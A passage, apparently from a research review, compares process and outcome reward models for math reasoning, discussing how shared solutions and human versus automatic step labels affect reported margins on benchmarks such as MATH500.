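| Chen and colleagues | yes | a judge | −1.0 to 2.5 |

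Results range from 16 points behind to 6 points ahead when the arms don't share solutions, but fall within a narrow band around a lead of one or two points when they do. Matching the solutions seems to reduce the spread at least as much as it reduces the lead, as one would expect if the choice of solutions can help either arm.

But the two halves of the table also differ in their labels. Every comparison with shared solutions used automatic step labels, while three of the four without them used human labels. Human labels contain information that completions don't, so part of the shrinkage could come from weaker labels. The small-scale OpenAI experiment is the only one with both shared solutions and labels close to human quality. Step labels did better in that experiment, but it has no printed figures to compare with the other rows.

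Conditional Reward Modeling scored about 7 points higher on MATH500 than an ordinary ORM trained on the same Monte Carlo data. Retrained on a sample of PRM800K for the state-propagation paper, it averaged 72.1%, while that paper's OVM averaged 73.9%. A method can therefore lead by a wide margin on one dataset and trail on another, so it is hard to generalise from a single well-matched result.
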